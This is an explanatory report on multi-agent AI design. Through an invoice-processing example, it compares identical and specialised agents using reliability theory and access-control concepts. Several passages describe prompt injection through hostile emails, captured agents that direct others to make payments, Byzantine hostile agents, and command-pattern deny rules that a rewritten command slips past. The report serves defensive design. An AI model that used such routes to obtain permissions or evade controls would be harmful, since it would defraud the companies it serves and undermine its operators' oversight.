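# Interchangeable and Specialised Agents in Multi-Agent AI Systems: How Roles, Tools and Data Access Change Risk

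## What makes agents interchangeable or specialised

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide work among themselves. Its builders have to decide how alike the agents should be. Interchangeable agents have the same model, instructions, tools, knowledge and data access, so any of them can take over another's work. Specialised agents differ in tools, knowledge or data access, so only some of them can do certain parts of the work. This decision affects how well the system does its job and how far trouble spreads when one agent breaks down or an attacker takes control of it. It is not obvious which design limits that spread better.

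*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, lists invoice processing among the uses of AI agents. When a supplier's invoice arrives by email, somebody has to read it, check it against the company's records of orders and bank details, pay it, and reply to the supplier. Software that does this needs four permissions: to read the inbox, read company records, send payments, and send email to outside addresses.

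### Agents, tools and permissions

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open an inbox or make a payment on its own. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools through which it acts. Reid and colleagues call this other software scaffolding. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, breaks the loop into steps. The agent receives an observation, such as a new email, and retrieves relevant information from its memory. It reasons about both, makes a plan and chooses an action. A tool carries out the action and returns a result, which goes into memory before the next round begins. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, a pipeline that puts every invoice through the same model calls in the same order is a workflow rather than an agent, because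 it follows a set plan.

A tool is a function that the scaffolding makes available to the model, such as searching the inbox or placing a payment order. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and details such as the supplier, account and sum. The scaffolding checks the request, runs the function and returns the result as text. A permission is anything the surrounding software lets an agent do or read, regardless of the agent's instructions.

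In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Delegation is one agent's request that another act for it. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, documented in *Subagents in the SDK*, the main agent delegates by passing the subagent a piece of text. The subagent normally starts without the main agent's conversation history and returns only its final message. It can have subagents of its own, by default down to three layers below the main agent.

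An orchestrator's request to a subagent does not grant permissions. The subagent uses the tools listed in its own definition, so if it has a tool that the orchestrator lacks, the orchestrator can use the subagent to do things it could not do directly. A request may limit how the subagent carries it out or leave that open, and the difference matters most when the requesting agent is not behaving as intended.

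### Five ways in which agents can differ

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, define an agent by six parts: role context, objectives, planning mechanisms, storage and knowledge, tools, and a reasoning function, which in these systems is the language model. This suits a study of performance. It suits a study of risk less well, because it has no separate place for the keys and passwords that open other systems to an agent. For present purposes two agents can differ in five things:

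- the role label, a job title in the instructions ("you are a payments clerk") that changes neither tools nor access;
- the underlying model;
- the tools;
- the knowledge, meaning the documents, guidance and stored memories that the agent works from;
- the data access, along with the credentials (keys, passwords, account rights) that make it possible.

Among the things that make an agent specialised, only its tools and its data access, including credentials, are limits that software enforces. A role label is text that changes what the model is likely to write next. Suppose two agents in an office have the same tools, including one for payments, but the instructions of one call it a records clerk and forbid it to pay anyone. Its model may still write a payment request, by mistake or because a sentence in an invoice led it to, and the scaffolding will then run the payment tool. If the agent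 did not have that tool, the request would fail because there would be no function to run. If it had the tool but no valid bank credential, the bank's computer would reject the request.

Anthropic also distinguishes instructions from permissions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The program enforces the permission rules, and instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

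An agent's model and knowledge are harder to classify. An operator can fix which model an agent runs on, but the model's tendencies and abilities don't block any particular act. A model that is bad at writing payment requests may still write one. An agent cannot quote a contract it has never seen, but another agent can paste the contract into a message, and two agents on the same model share everything the model learned in training. To keep an agent ignorant of something, the operator has to close off the source, which is again a matter of data access.

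Some enforced limits are firmer than others. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view. A rule that denies only certain commands leaves the tool available and compares the text of each command with a pattern. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. For example, a rule against "git push", which uploads code, does not block the same command written as "git -C . push". Limits on a web-reading tool also do little if the agent has a command line, because it can use other programs there to reach any address. Claude Code evaluates these rules before a tool runs, whereas the operating system's kernel imposes sandbox limits on command-line programs whatever the command does, according to guidance the University of Vermont updated in August 2026. A list of tools can therefore badly understate an agent's permissions,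 because the command line alone may let the agent do most of what the computer's user account can do.

Instructions still strongly affect what an agent does within the limits set by its tools and data access. Orogat and colleagues gave an agent running on a small model, gpt-4o-mini, a tool for a trip-planning task. When the instructions presented the tool as optional, the agent never called it and produced no valid plan. When they named the tool as the way to obtain prices, the agent called it and completed the task. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, called the tool under both wordings. An agent's usual behaviour thus depends on both its instructions and its model, while the worst it can do depends on the tools and data it can access. Evidence about its usual behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the worst it can do, and vice versa.

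### From identical copies to divided tools

The choice between interchangeable and specialised agents is a matter of degree. Four designs mark out the range.

| Design | Role label | Model | Tools and data access | Can one agent take over another's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Same | Same | Same | Yes, at once |
| One model under several labels | Different | Same | Same | Yes, with new instructions |
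| One model with divided tools | Usually different | Same | Different | Only if someone grants the missing access |
| Different models with divided tools | Usually different | Different | Different | Only with the missing access, and perhaps less well |

Agents that differ only in the role their instructions assign are not strictly interchangeable, because the difference may affect their work. But a clerk agent and an auditor agent with the same tools and the same bank key can do the same damage, so they count as interchangeable for questions about permissions.

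Qi and colleagues sort the field into homogeneous and heterogeneous systems. One of their homogeneous examples is CAMEL, an early framework that creates an "AI user" and an "AI assistant" from a single model, with the two differing mainly in their prompts. Another is ChatEval, in which agents running on one model debate an answer. Their heterogeneous examples include X-MAS, which builds teams from different models, and AutoGen, in which a commander agent deals directly with the user or the environment while its subordinates see only the context that passes through the commander.

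The two classes, homogeneous and heterogeneous, are too coarse for this report. An operator can run two agents on the same model and give the payment tool to only one of them, but Qi and colleagues assume that agents sharing a model will therefore have much the same range of actions and information. This pair would fit the survey's description of a homogeneous system by its model and of a heterogeneous system by its permitted actions. Agents on different models can also have identical tools. The table omits this combination, which matters when the concern is a flaw in the model itself. A finding about "heterogeneous agents" may therefore concern differences in models, tools or both, and it is worth checking which.

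Reid and colleagues look at how multi-agent systems are organised. One feature they use to distinguish systems is whether the agents are interchangeable or differ in tools, knowledge or data. They also describe four typical arrangements, which vary in how specialised the agents are.

The *single-agent equivalent* is one agent that carries out a task from end to end. There is no other agent it could be interchangeable with, but it holds every permission the task needs. Each agent in a set of identical copies also works this way.

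In an *orchestrator with specialised delegates* system, a central agent splits up the task and assigns the parts to agents for coding, writing, database queries or the use of particular software. The delegates usually have different tools. They generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides the work poorly, every agent downstream is affected.

A *collaborative swarm* is a decentralised group of agents that discuss a shared problem at length and produce an answer together. Reid and colleagues say the members may have specialised capabilities and different personas, and some frameworks create them as needed with role-specific prompts. A swarm can therefore fall almost anywhere between interchangeable and specialised, and its agents' job titles don't reliably indicate where.

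The *distributed task force* consists of long-running agents with separate standing duties, for example one each for human resources, finance and IT support. It is the most firmly specialised of the four arrangements, in both data and tools. Departments that set up their own agents may also use different models. Reid and colleagues do not count the model as a distinguishing feature because it does not change which arrangement a system belongs to, but they acknowledge that it is critical to how the system behaves.

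### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers compared similar and different agents long before language models could act as agents. In *Multiagent Systems*, a survey first published as a technical report in December 1997, Stone and Veloso (2000) organised the field by how much the agents differ and how much they communicate. The survey starts with the simplest case, a group of identical agents that exchange no messages, and builds up to very different agents that do.

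Around the same time, software engineers were turning the idea of a role into a design method. In *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny treated a system as a computational organisation made up of interacting roles. The teaching notes *Agent-Oriented Software Construction* list four attributes of a role in their method, Gaia: responsibilities, permissions, activities and protocols. Permissions are the rights of the role, so making an agent the payments clerk also determined what it was allowed to use.

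Frameworks for language models adopted the word "role", but often without the access rights that came with it. ChatDev, for example, organises its agents into fixed roles along a software-development pipeline that runs from planning through coding to testing. Qi and colleagues report that designers typically implement such roles through hand-made templates, often by writing role descriptions into the prompts. The older sense survives in the same survey, which defines a role's capability to include the actions an agent can take and the information it can see. The phrase "specialised agents" in a current paper is therefore ambiguous between the two senses. Orogat and colleagues ask whether a role works by naming an identity or by binding a capability, and the experiments suggest that the name alone adds little.

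How an agent gets its tools depends on the framework, and Orogat and colleagues compare three. In LangGraph, the developer arranges the work as a graph of steps. A tool can belong to an agent, which chooses whether to call it, or it can be a step of the graph, which runs whenever the work reaches it. CrewAI organises agents by role and attaches tools to them, without the option of a graph step. Concordia, a framework for simulations, routes every action through a shared environment, where a game master that also relies on a language model determines the effect. If the invoice office used LangGraph and made payment a step of the graph, no agent would need the payment tool, although some agent would still supply the account number and the sum.

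Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer list the tools for each subagent, and any tool left off the list is absent from that subagent's session. One example in the documentation pairs a code reviewer that can read and search files with a test runner that can also execute commands. The only required fields are a description of when to use the subagent and a prompt that sets out its role, so the tool list and the choice of model are optional. A subagent without a tool list inherits every tool available to subagents. Subagents defined with only the required fields therefore have the same tools, even if their roles differ.

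### Two designs for the invoice office

Design A has four identical agents, each with all four permissions. When an invoice arrives, any free agent reads it, checks it against the records, pays it and writes to the supplier. The agents can process four invoices at once without needing to communicate with each other. In Reid and colleagues' terms, these are four single-agent equivalents.

Design B has four specialists and an orchestrator. One specialist reads the inbox, one reads company records, one sends payments and one sends outside mail. The orchestrator holds none of these permissions but can ask any specialist to use its own. When an invoice arrives, the inbox agent passes it to the orchestrator, which asks the records agent to check it, then the payments agent to pay it, then the mail agent to send a letter. Design B has four permission grants, compared with sixteen in Design A. Judged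 by these grants alone, Design B follows the rule of least privilege, which says that each component should hold only the permissions its task needs.

The designs differ in more than specialisation. Design B also has a fifth agent, a centralised structure and many more messages, any of which could account for a difference in results. A clean test of specialisation would keep the orchestrator and vary only the subagents' roles, tools and data access. Few real systems can be compared this way, so much of the evidence may also reflect other design differences.

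There are four things to find out about the two designs.

Specialisation may improve the work in Design B because the records agent has fewer tools to choose among and shorter instructions to follow. But agents may lose a detail at each handover, such as a supplier's change of bank account. Researchers comparing specialised and interchangeable agents have to report whether the agents differed in label, model or tools, or the findings will not apply to other systems.

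If an agent in Design A stops, three others can do all of its work, but if the payment agent in Design B stops, nobody gets paid, even if the other agents are working well. Design A's advantage shrinks if the failure comes from something its agents share, and because they are copies, they share a great deal.

What an attacker gains by capturing one agent depends on that agent's permissions and on whether other agents act on its reports. An attacker may be able to capture an agent without breaking into any computer, by using prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or tool result that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. An office that reads invoices from strangers is regularly exposed to this risk. In Design A, a captured agent can read the records and send both money and mail. In Design B, a captured inbox agent can only read mail, but if the orchestrator accepts its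 report of a false invoice and passes the invoice on for payment, the payment agent becomes a confused deputy, a component that uses its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them.

In Design A, every agent has every permission. In Design B, the orchestrator itself holds the fewest permissions, but it has the most reachable permissions, which include those an agent can get other agents to use for it. The orchestrator can reach all four as long as the specialists do as it asks.

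## What reliability theory predicts when one agent fails

Reliability theory predicts how often a system fails from how often its parts fail and how the system depends on them. Suppose each specialist in the invoice office's Design B completes its share of an invoice 95% of the time. This figure is hypothetical and is used only to compare the designs.

### Chains, spares and majority votes

A series system works only if every part works. If the parts fail independently, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the reliability R of the whole is the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

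R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Design B is a series system, because an invoice needs all four specialists. Together they finish 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of invoices. The orchestrator is a fifth component in the series, and if it also succeeds 95% of the time, the figure drops to 77.4%. The calculations below leave out the orchestrator, so they slightly overstate Design B's reliability.

A parallel system works as long as one part works. It fails only if all its parts fail, so

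R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Lecture notes from James Madison University apply both formulas to four components with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A chain of four routers, all of which a message must pass through, works 45% of the time, while a group of four servers, any of which can serve a customer, works 99.94% of the time.

Design A resembles the servers. Suppose each copy does each of the four steps as well as the matching specialist, so it finishes 81.5% of invoices by itself. When one copy fails, another tries. All four fail on 0.185⁴ of invoices, or about 0.1%. To match that, each specialist in series would have to succeed 99.97% of the time.

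This result holds only if somebody notices that the first copy has failed, and if the failed attempt left nothing behind that makes a second one harmful. If a copy pays the supplier and then crashes before writing the letter, the next copy may pay again.

Spares are no help against a silent error, such as a payment of the wrong sum that the agent reports as a success. One remedy is to have several copies work out the same payment and let the majority decide before any money moves. Course notes from Auburn University give the general formula for a system that needs at least k of its n parts, which for two out of three reduces to

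R = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy is right 81.5% of the time, the majority of three copies is right about 91% of the time, and the majority of five is right 95% of the time. The gain is far smaller than with visible failures, and every invoice takes three or five times the work. Voting also lowers accuracy if the copies are usually wrong. Three copies that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

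A cheaper arrangement runs two copies and stops if they disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions two such systems. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its wing slats and flaps. If they differed too much, the system disconnected and the aircraft relied on its backup procedures. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. In the invoice office, two independent copies would both be right on 66% of invoices and both wrong on 3%, and a person would have to settle most of the remaining 30%.

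Design B can have spares too. With two of each specialist, a step fails only if both members of the pair fail, and the office finishes (1 − 0.05²)⁴, or 99.0%, of invoices when failures are visible. Two whole-job copies also cover each of the four steps twice, but they finish only 96.6%, because an invoice is lost if both copies fail, even at different steps. Copies that can pick up each other's half-finished invoices avoid these extra losses. The theory therefore favours spares at every step, and interchangeable agents provide them with the fewest agents, at least while failures are independent.

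### Failures with a shared cause

Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several components to the root cause.

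The usual way to put this into the calculation is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause takes out every copy together. If q is the chance that one copy fails on an invoice, a system of n copies in parallel fails with a probability of about

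βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

For the four copies in Design A, q is 0.185. If 30% of their failures are shared, the first term is 0.056 and the second is 0.0003, so the system fails on about 5.6% of invoices, compared with 0.1% if failures were independent. Extra copies shrink only the second term, so a system with a hundred copies would still fail on about 5.6%. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared term also doesn't depend on how the components vote.

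| Arrangement | Agents | Failures it guards against | Invoices that fail, all failures independent | Invoices that fail, 30% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each specialist | 4 | None | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Whole-job copies, one success is enough | 4 | Visible | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Whole-job copies, majority vote | 3 | Silent | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Two of each specialist | 8 | Visible | 1.0% | 6.3% |

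The last column counts shared failures only between agents that do the same job, so the figure for single specialists, which have no duplicates, does not change. If different specialists tended to fail on the same invoices, Design B would do better than 81.5%, because the overlapping failures would spoil fewer invoices. Shared causes of failure make spares less able to cover for one another, but they do not harm a chain in this way.

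A β of 30% is high for hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist that reaches 30% only if a system gets the worst mark on every factor. They also describe one in the safety standard IEC 61508, with values between 0.5% and 10%. Even a β of 5% would make Design A fail on about 1% of invoices, roughly nine times as often as if failures were independent. Both checklists predate language-model agents, so neither gives a value for them.

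There are good reasons to expect a high one. Hardware copies differ slightly and wear out at different times, whereas software copies are identical, according to another set of notes from James Madison University. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* states that redundant hardware gains from the independence of physical wear, and that the same gain does not automatically follow for design faults. Copies of an agent share the same design, software, procedures and environment, all of which Rausand and Lundteigen give as examples of coupling factors. A gap in the model's training or a mistake in the instructions is present in every copy. An outage at the company that runs the model stops all the copies, and would also stop Design B if the specialists used that company's models.

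Unlike ordinary software, a language model can produce different answers when run twice on the same input, so a second copy may succeed where the first failed. But the copies' failures are still not independent, because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of invoices are routine and a copy fails on 5% of them, while the other 20% have a confusing layout and a copy fails on 73% of those. Its overall failure rate is still about 18.5%. But all four copies fail on 0.73⁴, or 28%, of the confusing invoices, which is nearly 6% of all invoices. A β of 30% gave roughly the same result, even though here no copy influences another and each run varies randomly. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general argument for conventional programs in the 1980s.

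Shared errors also make agreement between agents less informative. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that several agents making the same mistake can look exactly like successful checking to a person monitoring the system. Using different models only partly reduces the problem. The same article cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

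### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The method's expected reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version. All 27 then ran on one million further cases. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

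Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. In Knight and Leveson's own test, the observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence. One pair of programs, from different universities, failed together on 325 cases, while their individual failure rates predict about two if the failures were independent.

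Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected in an earlier experiment.

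Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small program, and said voting might still improve reliability, though by less than it would if versions failed independently. Supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The data also conflict with a strict beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause makes every version fail. Only two versions failed in 551 of the 1,255 joint failures, and no more than eight of the 27 ever failed together, so that assumption would have been far too pessimistic.

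Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

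Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures made up more than half of the total. The worst trio failed 419 times, almost as often as one of the least reliable programs did alone (429). Voting thus removed errors peculiar to one program but not those that programs shared.

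Both experiments studied faults in finished programs, so they are indirect evidence about agents that handle invoices. Failures coincided even though different people wrote the 1986 programs and different models wrote many of the 2026 ones. Four copies of one agent start with less variety than either group, so the experiments suggest that their failures would coincide too.

### Stopped, wrong and hostile agents

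When an agent stops, it returns nothing, which the surrounding software can usually detect. In Design A, losing one copy cuts the office's capacity by a quarter, so a backlog builds up only if the office was already using more than three-quarters of its full capacity. In Design B, if the payments agent stops, the office can't process payments, even if the other agents have spare capacity.

An agent can fail by returning a plausible but wrong result. Suppose the records agent in Design B reports a supplier's old bank account. Neither the orchestrator nor the payments agent can open the records, so only the agent that made the error can notice it. In Design A, another copy can look up the account again, although it may misread the entry in the same way. Design B could get a comparable check by adding a second records agent on a different model, but that would give one more agent access to company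 records.

A hostile agent works against the system, for example after a prompt injection. Failure rates don't help much here, because an attacker doesn't pick invoices at random, and a text that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the next copy that reads it. A hostile agent can also tell different things to different agents, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits Lamport and others with the classical result that a system needs at least 3f + 1 components to tolerate f with such faults, so it needs four to tolerate one.

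An example with three copies shows why. Copy A tells copy B to pay an invoice and copy C to refuse it. C then tells B that A said "refuse", and B cannot tell whether A gave contradictory instructions or C is lying. With a report from a fourth copy, the honest copies can settle on the same answer by majority. If the scaffolding keeps a log that all the copies can read and none can alter, A can no longer tell each a different story, and the requirement becomes less strict, although a vote on whether the invoice is genuine still needs an honest majority.

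Voting works only if the voters can do the same job. A mail agent with no access to company records cannot independently check whether a bank account is correct, so the four specialists in Design B do not count as four voters. To withstand one hostile agent in each function, Design B would need four agents per function, or sixteen in all. Those agents would hold sixteen permission grants, as many as the four agents in Design A hold together.

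Even in Design A, where interchangeable copies can vote, the vote protects the office only if no copy can pay alone. As described, each copy has its own payment tool, so a hostile one can ignore the vote and send the money. The scaffolding would have to limit the copies' permissions by keeping the payment tool away from them and running it only after enough of them had approved the same payment.

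The classical bound limits what a system can guarantee against the worst possible behaviour, so good average results against agents that reason poorly do not contradict it. Zheng and colleagues claim that language-model agents can exceed the bound, because groups of seven often reached the right answer with six "malicious" members. The malicious agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, and a weak model makes mistakes without planning them to deceive the others. Each task also had ten questions that the researchers had picked to separate strong models from weak ones.

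### What the formulas need from experiments

An agent's failure rate depends on the task, the model and even the wording of the instructions, so engineers can't look it up as they might for a valve. The trip-planning agent that ignored an "optional" tool showed the effect of wording. The comparison above also assumed that a specialist is no better at its step than a generalist. If specialisation raised each agent from 95% to 98%, the chain would finish 92% of invoices instead of 81.5%. If each of three handovers between specialists then lost 2% of invoices, the figure would fall to 87%. Only experiments with faulty and healthy agents can show which effect is larger.

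The correlation between failures is just as uncertain and depends partly on how the agents communicate. Reid and colleagues describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Copies that discuss an invoice before they vote may therefore share more errors than copies that vote in private, even if both groups use the same model and instructions.

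Errors also change as they pass through a chain, but the series formula treats each agent as simply succeeding or failing. The records agent might notice an implausible sum that the inbox agent had misread, and correct it. Or it might take a misread supplier name, match it to a different company, and pass on a genuine bank account belonging to the wrong firm. The payments agent would then receive a more convincing error than the original. Reid and colleagues use the term cascading reliability failures for errors that spread and reinforce each other in this way. The beta-factor model does not cover them because it describes components that fail from one shared cause, whereas here one agent's failure causes the next.

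## What access-control theory predicts about the concentration of privilege

The reliability formulas are based on how often an agent fails, but security engineers start from the worst a component could do, because an attacker looks for that and can keep trying. Access control, the branch of computer security that covers who may do what in a system, is decades older than language-model agents. For the invoice office, it predicts that dividing permissions among specialists protects the company only if the agents can't get around the division by sending each other messages.

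### Least privilege and separation of duty

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included least privilege among eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to examine after somebody misuses a privilege. If the invoice office sends a wrong payment under Design A, any of the four agents could have sent it. Under Design B, only the payments agent could have, although another agent may have asked it to.

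Least privilege allows Design A, because each copy does the whole job and so needs all four permissions. The principle applies to a job as somebody has defined it, and specialisation makes the jobs smaller.

Giving agents smaller jobs still leaves much of their authority unrestricted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies least privilege at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient or amount the call may contain, how much of the result the model sees, and how much authority a subagent receives. Design B limits only which tools each agent can see, so its payments agent can still pay any sum to any account at any time.

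Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege is that a lock should need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that one mistake or one dishonest person is not enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. Accountants apply a similar idea, separation of duty, under which no party can complete a sensitive transaction alone. For instance, a clerk who enters a supplier's bank details may not also approve payments to that supplier.

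Design B divides the work but does not separate duties. Each of its four agents can use its own access without approval, so anyone who compromises the payments agent can empty the account. To separate duties, the scaffolding would have to hold each payment until a second agent or a person approved it. The approver should not rely on the same text as the payments agent, because one email could then mislead both.

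### The confused deputy

A program with the right permissions can do damage on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a separate file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory.

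The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority to write the statistics, but no way to specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

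Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition for agents. They represent permissions as a graph, G = (S, R). S is the set of "sources", which includes users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. R is a set of ordered pairs, and the pair (s₁, s₂) belongs to R if s₁ has permission to access or influence s₂. An agent that accesses a resource s_target is a confused deputy when

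(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R, where s_user ∈ S_auth,t

Here ∈ means "belongs to" and ∉ means "does not belong to". The user who started the task is s_user, and the agent is s_agent. S_auth,t is the set of users and system processes whose identity the system has verified at time step t. The definition describes a verified user who is not allowed to access a resource and an agent that is allowed to, and that accesses it at the user's request. In Siu and colleagues' example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everybody's salary, and the agent looks it up.

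A supplier's hostile email falls outside this definition because its sender is not a verified user. Siu and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction from an unverified source and takes an action that does not serve the user's task. Surapani and colleagues define "confused deputy" more broadly and count prompt injection as a variant of it. Their definition suits an office that receives email from outsiders.

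The definition also needs adjusting before it fits several agents. Suppose the orchestrator in Design B takes the place of the user and the payments agent takes the place of the agent. The orchestrator has no permission to pay, so every payment it requests meets the definition's formal conditions, even when the request is proper. To tell proper requests from improper ones, the system also has to record what each agent may ask for and on whose behalf.

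### Calculating reachable permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder asked about an imaginary user, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Checking the file's access list for O'Hara's name is not enough, because he might be able to change the list, or change who may change it, and so on. For the invoice office, the matching question is whether there is any way the inbox agent could send a payment. The answer depends on the permissions of all the agents and on which agents can direct which others.

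The calculation starts with the permissions that each agent holds.

| Agent | Read inbox | Read records | Send payments | Send outside mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy in Design A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inbox agent, Design B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Records agent, Design B | No | Yes | No | No |
| Payments agent, Design B | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mail agent, Design B | No | No | No | Yes |
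| Orchestrator, Design B | No | No | No | No |

The next step is to add a relation between agents, "can get to act". Write a → b if agent a can cause agent b to use its permissions as a chooses. If a → b and b → c, then a can work through b to direct c, so a → c goes on the list too. Repeating this until no new pair appears gives the transitive closure of the relation. If H(a) is the set of permissions that agent a holds, its reachable permissions are

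Reach(a) = H(a) ∪ H(b₁) ∪ H(b₂) ∪ …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are all the agents that a can direct, immediately or through others, and ∪ combines the sets.

The copies in Design A don't communicate, so the relation is empty and each copy reaches only the four permissions it already holds. In Design B, the orchestrator can direct all four specialists, so it reaches all four permissions even though it holds none itself.

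The permissions a specialist can reach depend on how the orchestrator treats its reports. If the orchestrator passes on any request that a report contains, the inbox agent can direct the orchestrator, which can direct the payments agent, and the closure adds "inbox agent → payments agent". The same applies to every other pair, so each specialist holds 1 of 4 permissions but reaches 4 of 4. Dividing the permissions then gives no protection against a captured agent. Design B even has five agents that reach everything, compared with four in Design A.

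Now suppose the specialists can return only checked data values. From the inbox agent, for example, the scaffolding accepts a supplier number on the company's list, an invoice number and a sum below a set limit, and discards the rest. Such a report cannot contain a request, so the specialists can no longer direct the orchestrator. Each specialist again reaches only one of the four, while the orchestrator still reaches all of them.

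For this to work, the check has to cover more than the format, because a correctly formatted account number may still belong to a thief. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorising a particular call with particular values. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three can limit an agent's tools, but none checks by default whether the values in each call are authorised. Developers who want the second arrangement have to build the check themselves and store the list of approved accounts where no model can alter it.

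An attacker also keeps some influence when values are checked, which the calculation does not reflect because it treats a permission as either reachable or not. A captured inbox agent could report a real supplier, a new invoice number and a plausible sum, and the orchestrator might start a payment. If the payments agent takes the account number from company records, the money goes to the real supplier. This keeps the money from an outsider, but not from a supplier who bills for work it never did.

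An agent can direct another without sending it a message. If two agents share a file of notes and one treats the notes as instructions, the other can direct it by writing in the file. Saltzer and Schroeder warn, in their principle of least common mechanism, that anything several users share is a possible path for information between them. An agent that can edit another's instructions or tool list can also direct it, much as O'Hara might edit the access list.

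An agent can gain access to data beyond its own permissions even with no attacker present. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks when agents interact within businesses, sets up an assistant that can search only a public staff directory and a specialist that can read full private records. A user without access to private data makes an ordinary planning request and doesn't ask for any. The assistant has to consult the specialist, which answers in free text. Judged only by its own access, the assistant is harmless, but what the user learns depends on how much of the record the specialist includes in its answer.

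The closure shows what could happen but not how often. Suppose a hostile email captures the inbox agent 50% of the time, the orchestrator passes on the resulting request 20% of the time, and the payments agent complies 90% of the time. Each email then has a 9% chance of causing a payment. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices them, 30 emails have a 94% chance of causing at least one payment, so the calculation should include links that work only occasionally.

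### Exposure to hostile text and the size of each agent's holdings

Specialisation can protect the office by reducing how many agents read text written by strangers and how many permissions each agent holds. Neither change alone helps much against an attacker who writes to the inbox.

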